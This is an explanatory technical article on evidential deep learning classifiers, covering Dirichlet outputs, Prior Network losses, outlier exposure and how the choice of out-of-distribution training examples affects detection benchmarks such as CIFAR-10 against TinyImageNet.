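# Out-of-distribution examples in the training of evidential models: why they are used, what they cost and how to do without them

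## What does an evidential model output, and how should it react to unfamiliar inputs?

An evidential model is a neural network classifier that outputs a probability distribution over class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs only one probability per class. A single run of an evidential network (a "forward pass") gives both a prediction and a measure of how well supported it is. Other methods obtain such a measure by training several networks, or by running one network many times with random parts switched off, and comparing the answers. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the amount of computation those methods need as a main motive for the evidential approach.

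The measure matters because classifiers in use receive inputs that their training data never covered. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) gives the example of a network that learned to read handwritten digits and then receives a picture of a cat. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the training set represents and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise, so the cat is OOD for the digit network. Some evidential models learn to flag such inputs only if their training includes OOD examples. Nobody can collect a representative sample of all possible OOD inputs, and much research since 2018 has examined the drawbacks of training on OOD examples and how to manage without them.

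### What a single probability vector leaves out

A standard classifier computes a real number z_k, called a logit, for each of K classes and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Ulmer and colleagues use two classes with overlapping clusters of examples to show what these probabilities leave out. The classifier can output 0.5 for each class both when an input lies where the clusters overlap, so that the two labels really are about equally common there, and when it lies far from both clusters, where the training data gives no ground for any answer.

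Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For example, some handwritten zeros will look like sixes however many digits one collects (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*). Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention and that the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, distinguish a further kind, distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between training and test data. Bayesian work treats it as part of epistemic uncertainty.

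Whether or not the distinction between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs is a convention, it affects the decision to label more data. Collecting and labelling more inputs of the same kind makes sense when a model is uncertain because an input is unfamiliar, but is mostly wasted effort when the input is ambiguous.

An unfamiliar input also does not reliably produce an uncertain softmax output. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and gave it to LeNet, a small, early image classifier. LeNet classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees of rotation and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers.

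### The Dirichlet distribution

An evidential model avoids the problem by predicting how plausible each possible probability vector is. With three classes, the possible vectors (p₁, p₂, p₃) fill a triangle, the simplex, in which each corner stands for certainty in one class and the centre for equal odds. A Dirichlet distribution lays a density over that triangle:

Dir(p | α) = Γ(S) / [Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)] × p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K−1)

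Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The network outputs only the concentration parameters α₁, …, α_K, which are positive numbers, one per class. Their sum, S, is the total concentration, also written α₀ and called precision or Dirichlet strength.

The mean of the distribution gives class k the probability m_k = α_k / S, which determines the prediction. The variance of p_k is m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1), so for a fixed mean, a larger S gives a tighter distribution. For models that start from a flat prior of one per class, vacuity is K / S, a score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when the model has no evidence.

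One can read α as a count of the examples observed in each class. The count starts at (1, 1, 1), under which every probability vector is equally likely, and each example adds one to its class's parameter. Bayes' rule gives exactly this update, so (101, 1, 1) is the result of 100 observations of class 1 and none of the others. A neural network, however, computes α from features of the input, and nothing guarantees that the result matches a count of similar training examples.

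Here are three outputs that a well-behaved three-class model might give:

| α | Situation | Mean | S | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | confident prediction | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 103 | 0.03 |
| (50, 50, 1) | ambiguous input | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 101 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1, 1) | unfamiliar input | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 1 |

The confident and the ambiguous output have nearly the same S. The model has plenty of evidence in both cases, but for the ambiguous input the evidence supports two classes equally. Only the unfamiliar input leaves S at its minimum. The means also differ in this table, but outputs with different S can have the same mean. For example, (50, 50, 50) has the same mean as (1, 1, 1), but its S is 150 and its vacuity is 0.02. A softmax classifier would output one third for each class in both cases.

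### Turning the output into one score

Flagging inputs automatically requires reducing the Dirichlet to a single number. The simplest choice is maximum probability, the largest m_k, where a low value means high uncertainty. Predictive entropy, −Σ m_k ln m_k, takes all classes into account and ranges from 0 when one class has probability 1 to ln K when all K classes are equally likely. Both measures depend only on the Dirichlet's mean, so multiplying every concentration parameter by ten changes neither.

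Mutual information does depend on S. It takes the predictive entropy and subtracts the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet covers:

MI = −Σ m_k [ln m_k − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. If the vectors all lie close together, the two entropies almost cancel, even when every one of the vectors is itself undecided. If the vectors favour different classes, the difference is large. Ulmer and colleagues explain the quantity as the information that the true label would add about the class probabilities.

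Differential entropy measures how evenly the density covers the triangle, and also depends on S:

h = ln B(α) + (S − K)ψ(S) − Σ (α_k − 1)ψ(α_k)

Here B(α) is Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K) / Γ(S). The flat Dirichlet has the highest differential entropy of all. The values can be negative, because a density can exceed 1, and only their order matters for detection. Vacuity is the one score in common use that depends on S and, for a given number of classes, on nothing else. With the three outputs above and the extra case (50, 50, 50), the formulas give:

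| α | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.008 | −7.27 |
| (50, 50, 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.009 | −5.21 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.007 | −3.83 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Predictive entropy is identical in the last two rows, while mutual information is about forty times higher for (1, 1, 1). Differential entropy is also highest for the flat distribution, but it rises steadily across the three well-supported cases. Malinin and Gales note that it captures some data uncertainty as well as distributional uncertainty.

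An experiment on artificial data shows how predictive entropy and differential entropy differ in practice. The data consist of three classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, and the model is a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units. When the clouds are far apart, both measures are low where there is training data and high elsewhere. When the clouds overlap heavily, predictive entropy is high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it no longer identifies the unfamiliar region. Differential entropy stays low over the whole region of training data and rises outside it.

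### How researchers test detection

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. With 100 images of each kind there are 10,000 mixed pairs, and an AUROC of 95% means that the OOD image has the higher score in 9,500 of them (ties count half). Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means that ID inputs tend to get higher uncertainty scores than OOD inputs.

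AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A model with a vacuity of 0.02 on every ID image and 0.03 on every OOD image would reach 100%, although 0.03 hardly indicates an absence of evidence. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that even when evidential methods work well on downstream tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty quantification. Although a high AUROC is good evidence that a model can separate two particular datasets, it is weak evidence that the value of S means what the theory intends.

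The result can also depend on the choice of score. Malinin and Gales trained their evidential model to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it against Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. On clean images, predictive entropy, mutual information and differential entropy all gave an AUROC of at least 99.5%. They then added strong random noise to the MNIST images in both training and testing, which made the digits hard to classify. Predictive entropy fell to 51.8%, close to chance, while differential entropy stayed at 99.8%. Mutual information fell to 22.3%, which is odd for a score that depends on S and suggests that the S-dependent scores are not interchangeable.

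For colour images, the standard ID dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Researchers train a model on it, then test the model on a mix of CIFAR-10 test images and images from another dataset, often SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) or TinyImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object). Malinin and Gales used both and noted that TinyImageNet is closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN is, because it is a dataset of real objects.

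Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN (images of house numbers) is far and TinyImageNet is nearer. Gillis and Trappenberg also list CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, among the common test sets. There is no fixed border between near and far, and both terms are relative to the training data, so SVHN is ID for a model trained on it.

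In Malinin and Gales's experiments, a plain softmax classifier with predictive entropy as its score reached an AUROC of 90.8% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 88.7% against TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so a score that ignores S does fairly well on it. An evidential model that reaches 92% has therefore gained very little over the softmax classifier, even though chance is 50%.

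### Where the models came from, and what they need

In 2018, two groups published classifiers that output a Dirichlet distribution, and they started from different ideas. Malinin and Gales, at Cambridge, started from ensembles. When many separately trained networks receive the same input, each prediction is a point on the triangle, and the points cluster if the predictions are similar and scatter if they are not. Malinin and Gales's Prior Network outputs a distribution over such points directly, and its training loss requires OOD examples.

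Sensoy and colleagues started from subjective logic, which has roots in the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. It divides a total mass of one between beliefs in particular classes and a remainder for "I do not know". Each class has evidence e_k ≥ 0 and belief e_k / S, and the remainder, K / S, is the vacuity. The matching Dirichlet has α_k = e_k + 1. In their ten-class example, a belief of 0.8 in one class and none in the others leaves a remainder of 0.2. S is then 10 / 0.2 = 50, the evidence for the favoured class is 40, and α is (41, 1, …, 1). Their network replaces the softmax with a layer that outputs non-negative evidence, and its loss uses only ordinary training data. They named the method evidential deep learning, a term that Ulmer and colleagues also apply to Prior Networks.

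In both lines of work, the Dirichlet should be sharp near a corner for a clear input, sharp between the classes for an ambiguous one, and flat for an OOD input. Ulmer and colleagues also describe a later variant that concentrates the density along the edges of the triangle for OOD inputs. A symmetric Dirichlet has that shape when its parameters are below one, so S is small in this case too.

Ordinary training does not ensure this. Suppose the network sets α_k = exp(z_k), so that the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies S by exp(c) but changes neither the mean nor the standard cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Such training therefore leaves S undetermined, as Malinin and Gales observe. A loss that does involve S fixes its value on the training examples, but its value elsewhere depends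 on how the network extrapolates. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that the original evidential method becomes less confident on hard inputs near a class boundary but stays highly confident on OOD inputs, despite the strong detection results in its first paper. The methods differ in how they make S low on inputs unlike anything in the training set, where a loss over ID data places no direct constraint on it.

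## Why do some methods need out-of-distribution examples in training?

A loss on in-distribution (ID) data does not control the total concentration S elsewhere. Some methods therefore also train the model to give a lower S on examples from outside the distribution, called the outlier training set. This solves part of the problem, and the mathematics of the loss shows which part.

### How certainty can rise away from the data

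An evidential model can be much more certain about a point well outside its training data than about any point inside. This can happen in a network with three classes and α_k = exp(z_k), whose logits z_k are linear functions of the input, as in logistic regression. Suppose all three logits are zero at some starting point and only the first grows in a particular direction. At the edge of the training data the logits are (3, 0, 0), so S = e³ + 2 ≈ 22. At twice that distance from the starting point they are (6, 0, 0), so S = e⁶ + 2 ≈ 405. The predicted probability of class 1 rises from 0.91 to 0.995, while mutual information, which should rise on unfamiliar inputs, falls from 0.038 to 0.002.

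With symmetric classes, this happens in every direction. If the three class centres form an equilateral triangle, the weight vectors of the logistic regression point towards its corners, 120 degrees apart. Any direction out of the triangle lies within 60 degrees of one of these vectors, so at least one logit grows without limit and S grows exponentially. Using a more flexible network does not remove the problem. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are piecewise linear, and they eventually become linear along any straight line out of the data. A flexible network could lower S outside the data without changing its output on any training example, but the ID loss would be the same, so nothing in the training favours the version with low S.

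Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, observed this in an experiment with three overlapping Gaussian classes whose centres are equally far apart. He trained five logistic regression models with an evidential loss on ID data only, using a setting that pulls S towards 23 on the training examples. The test data included 100 OOD points on a noisy ring around the classes. Mutual information fell with distance from the training data, so it tended to be lower on the ring than inside it, which wrongly indicated that the OOD points were more familiar. Predictive entropy was high along the boundaries between classes, where it should be, but low far from the data, so neither score could identify the OOD points.

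Corbière attributes the failure to the linearity of the setting, but a test by Shen and colleagues suggests that an ordinary neural network may not do better. They used three compact, well-separated clusters in the plane and a small network with rectified linear units. A model trained on ID data alone, with no density estimate, could not distinguish the region of the training data from the rest of the plane, while a model with the same kind of output and an outlier training set could.

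On images, the failure can be milder. When Corbière trained an evidential model on CIFAR-10 without outliers, the values of S for CIFAR-10 test images and TinyImageNet images largely overlapped. S did not grow uncontrollably, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well than it should. ID-only training does not always fail, however, since several ID-only models detected OOD images well in image experiments by Shen and colleagues.

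### The Prior Network loss

Malinin and Gales dealt with the problem in 2018 by giving their Prior Network a different target distribution for each kind of data. The target is a sharp Dirichlet near the true class's corner of the simplex for an ID example, and the flat Dirichlet for an outlier.

The loss measures the distance between target and output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For two Dirichlet distributions with parameters α and β and totals S_α and S_β, it has an exact formula:

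KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β)] = ln Γ(S_α) − ln Γ(S_β) + Σ [ln Γ(β_k) − ln Γ(α_k)] + Σ (α_k − β_k)[ψ(α_k) − ψ(S_α)]

Training therefore needs no sampling from the Dirichlet. With e_y for the vector that has a one at the true class y and zeros elsewhere, the complete loss is

L = E_in KL[Dir(1 + ν e_y) ‖ Dir(α(x))] + γ E_out KL[Dir(1) ‖ Dir(α(x))]

E_in is the average over ID examples, E_out is the average over the outlier training set, and the bold 1 inside Dir is a vector of ones. The target strength ν is the amount of evidence that the model should assign to an ID example, and the outlier weight γ sets how much the outliers count. With three classes and ν = 100, an ID example of class 1 has the target (101, 1, 1) and an outlier has the target (1, 1, 1). These are the confident and unfamiliar outputs from the tables above.

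This form of the ID target comes from *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019). In their 2018 version, they chose the target's total S directly and multiplied it by the class probabilities. Probabilities of exactly one and zero would make the target an infinitely narrow spike, which is hard to train towards, so they moved a little probability from the correct class to the others. The 2019 version gets the same smoothing by leaving one unit on every class.

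Training needs both terms. A network trained with only the ID term could output a high S for every input without penalty, while one trained with only the outlier term could output the flat Dirichlet everywhere and never learn to classify.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The loss above uses the forward divergence, with the target first and the model second. In 2019 Malinin and Gales argued that this was a mistake because of its effect on ambiguous ID inputs, and they reversed the order.

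Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 half of the time and to class 2 otherwise. In training, the target is (101, 1, 1) for half of these inputs and (1, 101, 1) for the rest. Minimising the average forward divergence is equivalent to fitting one Dirichlet to an equal mixture of the two targets, which has one peak in the corner of class 1 and another in the corner of class 2. The forward divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no density to a region where the target has some. The model therefore has to cover both corners, and a single Dirichlet can only do this by spreading out.

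The single Dirichlet that minimizes the forward divergence must match the mixture's average value of ln p_k for each class. Solving these equations gives α ≈ (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), so S ≈ 0.73. An input about which the model has plenty of evidence therefore gets a lower S than the outlier target, whose S is 3. The fitted Dirichlet also gives class 3 a probability of 0.23, even though class 3 never occurs for these inputs.

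The reverse divergence, KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1 + ν e_y)], combines the targets differently. Apart from a normalising constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in the concentration parameters, so averaging the log densities of several Dirichlets gives the log density of another Dirichlet, whose parameters are the averages of the originals. For the ambiguous input, the averaged parameters are (51, 51, 1), with S = 103. This density has a single sharp peak halfway between the corners of classes 1 and 2, which is the intended output for such an input.

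Writing out the reverse divergence also shows what each part of the loss does. Up to a constant, the loss on an ID example is

ν [ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)] − h(α)

where h is the differential entropy of the output. Since ψ(x) is close to ln x for large x, the bracket is close to −ln(α_y / S), the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The ID term is thus roughly ν times the usual classification loss, with an additional reward for a spread-out Dirichlet that stops S from growing beyond K + ν. On an outlier only −h(α) remains, so the outlier term simply maximises differential entropy.

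Malinin and Gales compared the forward and reverse divergences on artificial data with three heavily overlapping classes. They set ν to 100 and γ to 1 and sampled the outliers from a thin shell around the data. With the forward divergence, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries inside the data than outside the data. With the reverse divergence, it was low inside the data and high outside it.

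On image datasets the change affected accuracy above all. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model misclassified, averaged over five training runs, with no auxiliary classification loss:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Prior Network, forward | Prior Network, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | not reported | 28.1 |

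The forward version nearly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10. This is a larger increase than ambiguous labels alone would suggest, because CIFAR-10 has few of them, so some of it may come from the difficulty of the optimisation. Detection also improved. With CIFAR-100 as the outlier training set, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet rose from 92.4% to 95.7%.

Malinin and Gales point out that the forward divergence is a sensible choice when the correct target distribution for each input, or a set of samples from it, is available, but class labels provide neither.

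### Other targets for outliers

Training on outliers does not require a Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales describe earlier softmax classifiers that learned sharp predictions on ID data and flat ones on outliers, which came either from synthetic noise or from another dataset. The usual name for this approach is now outlier exposure. For a classifier with predicted probabilities p_k(x), one can write its loss as

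L = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + γ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x)]

The loss on in-distribution examples is ordinary cross-entropy. The loss on outliers is lowest when the model gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. This method adds only one term to the standard training loss, but the model still outputs a plain probability vector, which cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

Nandy and colleagues (2020) kept the Dirichlet but changed the outlier target. According to Shen and colleagues, the new objective pushes the concentration parameters of outliers below one, which moves the density to the edges and corners of the triangle. The title of Nandy and colleagues' paper refers to maximising the representation gap between ID and OOD examples, and a three-class example shows how the new target widens it. The flat Dirichlet has an S of 3 and a mutual information of 0.27, while (0.1,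 0.1, 0.1) has an S of 0.3 and a mutual information of 0.84, not far below the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If imperfect training leaves some difficult ID inputs with a nearly flat Dirichlet, this target still keeps the outliers apart from them. Shen and colleagues call the objective ad hoc, and it does not fit the common form they use for most other evidential losses.

### What the trained model estimates

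Shen and colleagues showed that many evidential losses are versions of one objective. In the notation used here, with D for a divergence in either direction, it is

L = E_in D[Dir(1 + ν e_y), Dir(α(x))] + γ E_out D[Dir(1), Dir(α(x))]

With γ > 0, this is the Prior Network loss, in its forward or reverse version. With γ = 0 and the reverse divergence, it is equivalent to several losses that use no outliers and had quite different original justifications. Many of these losses explicitly pull predictions towards the flat Dirichlet. With γ = 0, this pull limits S on ID examples but has no direct effect elsewhere, so it is not a substitute for outliers.

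The common form makes it possible to calculate what an ideal network would output. Assume that the network can represent any function, that the data are unlimited and that training finds the lowest possible loss. Let η(x) be the true label distribution, the vector of probabilities with which an input x belongs to each class. For γ = 0 and the reverse divergence, Shen and colleagues proved that the optimal output is

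α(x) = 1 + ν η(x)

This fixed target does not depend on the number of training examples, which makes the uncertainty awkward to interpret. The theorem does not cover outliers, but the result for a mix of in-distribution examples and outliers follows from the same averaging of log densities.

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the ID data and of the outlier training set at x. The contribution of x to the loss is

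p_in(x) Σ_c η_c(x) KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + ν e_c)] + γ p_out(x) KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)]

Dividing by p_in(x) + γ p_out(x) does not change which α is best. Define

w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + γ p_out(x)]

The targets Dir(1 + ν e_c) now have the weights w(x) η_c(x), the flat target has the weight 1 − w(x), and all the weights add up to one. Under the reverse divergence the best output is the Dirichlet whose parameters are the weighted average of the target parameters:

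α(x) = w(x) [1 + ν η(x)] + [1 − w(x)] · 1 = 1 + ν w(x) η(x)

Malinin and Gales had already noted in words that the parameters are interpolated at the border between ID data and outliers, to a degree that depends on γ, and the formula gives that degree. The entries of η(x) add up to one, so the parameters add up to S(x) = K + ν w(x), whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

At a point where ID data and outliers are equally dense, γ = 1 gives w = 0.5. With ν = 100, the ideal output there is (51, 1, 1) if the input clearly belongs to class 1 of three, and (26, 26, 1) if it is split evenly between classes 1 and 2. S is 53 in both cases, halfway between 3 and 103. Raising γ to 5 has the same effect as making the outliers five times as dense, so w falls to 1/6 and S to about 20.

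The same reasoning works for outlier exposure. Its ideal output at x is w(x) η(x) + [1 − w(x)] / K, a blend of the true label distribution and the uniform one. For an input that clearly belongs to class 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| w | Evidential output α | S | Vacuity | Probability of class 1, evidential | Probability of class 1, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
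| 0.5 | (51, 1, 1) | 53 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | (11, 1, 1) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Vacuity stays low until outliers are much denser than the ID data. It reaches one half only at w = 0.03, where outliers are about 32 times as dense. An input with a vacuity of 0.06 is as likely to be an outlier as not, so it would be wrong here to read that value as "almost no doubt that this input is familiar". A larger ν makes this problem worse, but AUROC does not fall, because S still rises steadily with w.

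Outlier exposure reacts sooner, but it can give an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one the same maximum probability. An ID input that is split evenly between two classes gets a maximum probability of 0.5, and so does an input that clearly belongs to one class but has w = 0.25, since 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5. The ideal Prior Network separates the two cases, with an S of 103 for the ambiguous input and 28 for the other. This is the clearest theoretical advantage of a Dirichlet output when outliers are available, and it matters most for data with many ambiguous examples.

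### A ratio between two densities

One can solve the formula for the densities. An ideal network's total gives w = (S − K) / ν, and from w follows

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = γ w / (1 − w)

S reflects how common an input is among the ID data relative to the outlier training set. A binary classifier trained to separate ID data from outliers with the logistic loss, with weight γ on the outliers, would ideally output w(x). The reverse Prior Network's evidence α − 1 is ν w(x) η(x), so its proportions give the class probabilities and its total is ν times that classifier's ideal output.

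This differs from measuring how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose an input is a thousand times rarer in the ID data than a typical training example, and a hundred times rarer still among the outliers. Then w is 0.99 and S is 102, nearly the maximum, although the model has had hardly any training examples like that input. Conversely, a common ID input can get a reduced S if it also turns up often in the outlier set, although the training data cover it well.

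Where both densities are zero, w is undefined and the loss does not constrain the output. Outliers shrink this unconstrained region but do not remove it. In two dimensions, a thin shell of outliers can surround the ID data completely, and a network that gives a low S on the shell may well keep it low further out, though nothing in the loss requires this. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and no dataset comes close to filling the space around the ID images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as its outliers, a photograph of a house number resembles neither set. Its S depends on which features the network learned to separate the two sets and on whether house numbers share them, so test results vary with the choice of outliers.

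No real network reaches the ideal that the formula describes, and with finite data the boundary between covered and uncovered regions is not sharp. Networks do generalise from outliers to other inputs, or the method would work only on the training outliers. But this generalisation is the same kind of extrapolation that ID-only training depends on, only with more training examples.

### The link to energy-based detection

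A separate line of work arrived at nearly the same mechanism without any Dirichlet distribution. Shen and colleagues describe a detector by Liu and colleagues that uses an ordinary classifier and computes the free energy of an input from its logits:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

For a network with α_k = exp(z_k), the sum is S, so the energy is −ln S. Corbière also notes that the detector's score corresponds to ln S. The score can be computed for any trained softmax classifier, but ordinary cross-entropy does not determine S, so a useful result depends on S having come out higher on ID data by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore also proposed a loss that enforces this with outliers:

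L = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + τ { E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²] }

Here m_in and m_out are thresholds, with m_in below m_out, and τ is a weight. The loss penalises ID examples whose energy is above m_in and outliers whose energy is below m_out. Shen and colleagues point out that setting m_in = −ln ν and m_out = −ln K makes the correspondence with evidential training explicit. An energy of at most m_in then means that S is at least ν, and an energy of at least m_out means that S is at most K.

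Cross-entropy leaves S free, so the energy terms alone determine its ideal value. Where ID data and outliers overlap, the best energy is the weighted average w m_in + (1 − w) m_out, with γ = 1 in the definition of w. This gives S = ν^w K^(1−w). For ν = 100, K = 3 and w = 0.5, S is about 17, compared with 53 for the reverse Prior Network. In both cases S rises with w, so the two detectors would rank inputs in the overlap identically and get the same score there on any test based on ranking.

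An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the view that the target for S matters more than the rest of the Dirichlet formulation. They replaced the reverse divergence in several evidential methods with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters, and detection performance on image datasets stayed comparable. On their artificial data, the presence of outliers or of a density estimate also made more difference than the form of the loss. They conclude that evidential models of this kind are best understood as energy-based OOD detectors that use the Dirichlet for computational convenience.

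## How much does detection depend on which outliers are used?

The choice of outlier training set can change an evidential model's AUROC by 14 percentage points, and a poor choice can leave the model no better than one that never saw an outlier. Corbière showed this by training evidential models on CIFAR-10 with different outlier sets. He used the same VGG-16 image network each time and trained it with the reverse-divergence loss. TinyImageNet supplied the OOD test images, and mutual information was the score:

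| Outlier training set | Contents | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | photographs from 100 other classes | 92.6 |
| LSUN | photographs of scenes | 82.9 |
| None | – | 80.6 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 78.5 |

Training with SVHN as outliers clearly did not help. Chance may explain some of the deficit, because the result without outliers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs.

The values of S explain the differences. Each model learned to give a low S to its own training outliers, but only the model trained with CIFAR-100 also gave a clearly lower S to TinyImageNet images, which it had not been trained on. Corbière suggests that CIFAR-100 generalised well because its creators had collected it in the same way as CIFAR-10. A network can hardly separate the two sets by image quality or framing, so it has to learn what the ten ID classes look like. House numbers differ from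 CIFAR-10 in almost every respect, and the network can recognise them with a feature that responds to digits. A photograph of an unfamiliar object doesn't activate that feature, so the network treats it as ID.

We would expect this if S reflects a ratio of two densities. A TinyImageNet photograph is rare in both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it resembles CIFAR-10 far more, so a high S is close to the correct ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues more generally that some successful detection methods compare an input's likelihood under two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second.

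Corbière adds that earlier work on evidential models had used only outlier sets that were fairly close to the ID data. Malinin and Gales, for example, used CIFAR-100, the most favourable set in the table. Users without such a set can expect worse detection.

Detection also depends on the uncertainty score. Corbière's score, KLoS, is the KL divergence between the model's output and the sharp Dirichlet that is the training target for the predicted class, so it rises when S is either unusually high or low. On a model trained without outliers, KLoS reached 85.4% on TinyImageNet, more than mutual information achieved on models trained with LSUN or SVHN as outliers.

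### Random noise as outliers

Someone who does not know which OOD inputs to expect could use random noise as the outliers, since it requires no extra dataset and is not tailored to any particular test set. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained Prior Networks this way for comparison with their own method, which replaces outliers with a density estimate. For MNIST digits, they also trained a Prior Network with FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, as the outliers.

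They used S as the score and measured detection with AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector reaches 100%, but the chance level depends on the proportion of ID inputs in the test, so the figures are not comparable with AUROC. The OOD test images came from FashionMNIST and from KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. In a second version of each test, the pixel values of the OOD images ran from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1:

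| Model and training outliers | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | KMNIST, unscaled | FashionMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, uniform noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Prior Network, FashionMNIST | 78.1 | 100.0 | 9.1 | 87.5 |
| Posterior Network, none | 94.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training the Prior Network with FashionMNIST as the outliers let it detect FashionMNIST perfectly and improved its detection of KMNIST, though the Posterior Network did much better on KMNIST without any outliers. The Prior Network still failed on unscaled characters, even though unscaled images should be the easiest to detect because their values lie far outside the range of the training data. This fits the earlier observation that S can grow with distance from the data where no training outliers keep it low.

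The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less fair to Prior Networks. The noise-trained VGG-16 model with the reverse loss had an accuracy of only 64.8%, far below that of Malinin and Gales's own model with that loss. Something other than the choice of outliers may have gone wrong in training, which could also have harmed detection. This objection does not apply to Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 numerical features per example, because the noise-trained Prior Network had an accuracy of 99.4% there. Its AUC-PR on two classes left out of training was still only 38.1%, compared with 88.7% for the Posterior Network.

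Charpentier and colleagues also argue that training on OOD examples is hopeless in principle, because no finite set can represent everything outside the data distribution. But an incomplete set can still be useful if the features a network learns from it carry over to other OOD inputs, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Large and varied outlier sets

The best-known evidence that they can carry over comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the paper that gave outlier exposure its name. They took trained softmax classifiers and continued the training for a few epochs with the outlier term added to the loss. For small images the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. For larger photographs they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The test data consisted of other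 kinds of OOD input, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the method to any of them. They reported these average AUROCs, with maximum probability as the score:

| ID dataset | Without outliers (%) | With outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The method also worked on text. Using Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the AUROC of a film review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and gains on ImageNet in recent benchmarks are much smaller.

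To find out what makes an outlier set effective, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes. They measured AUC-PR, this time for detecting OOD inputs, where chance was about 17%. AUC-PR rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. The full web collection gave 90.5%, but 50,000 of its images worked almost as well, so variety seems to matter more than size.

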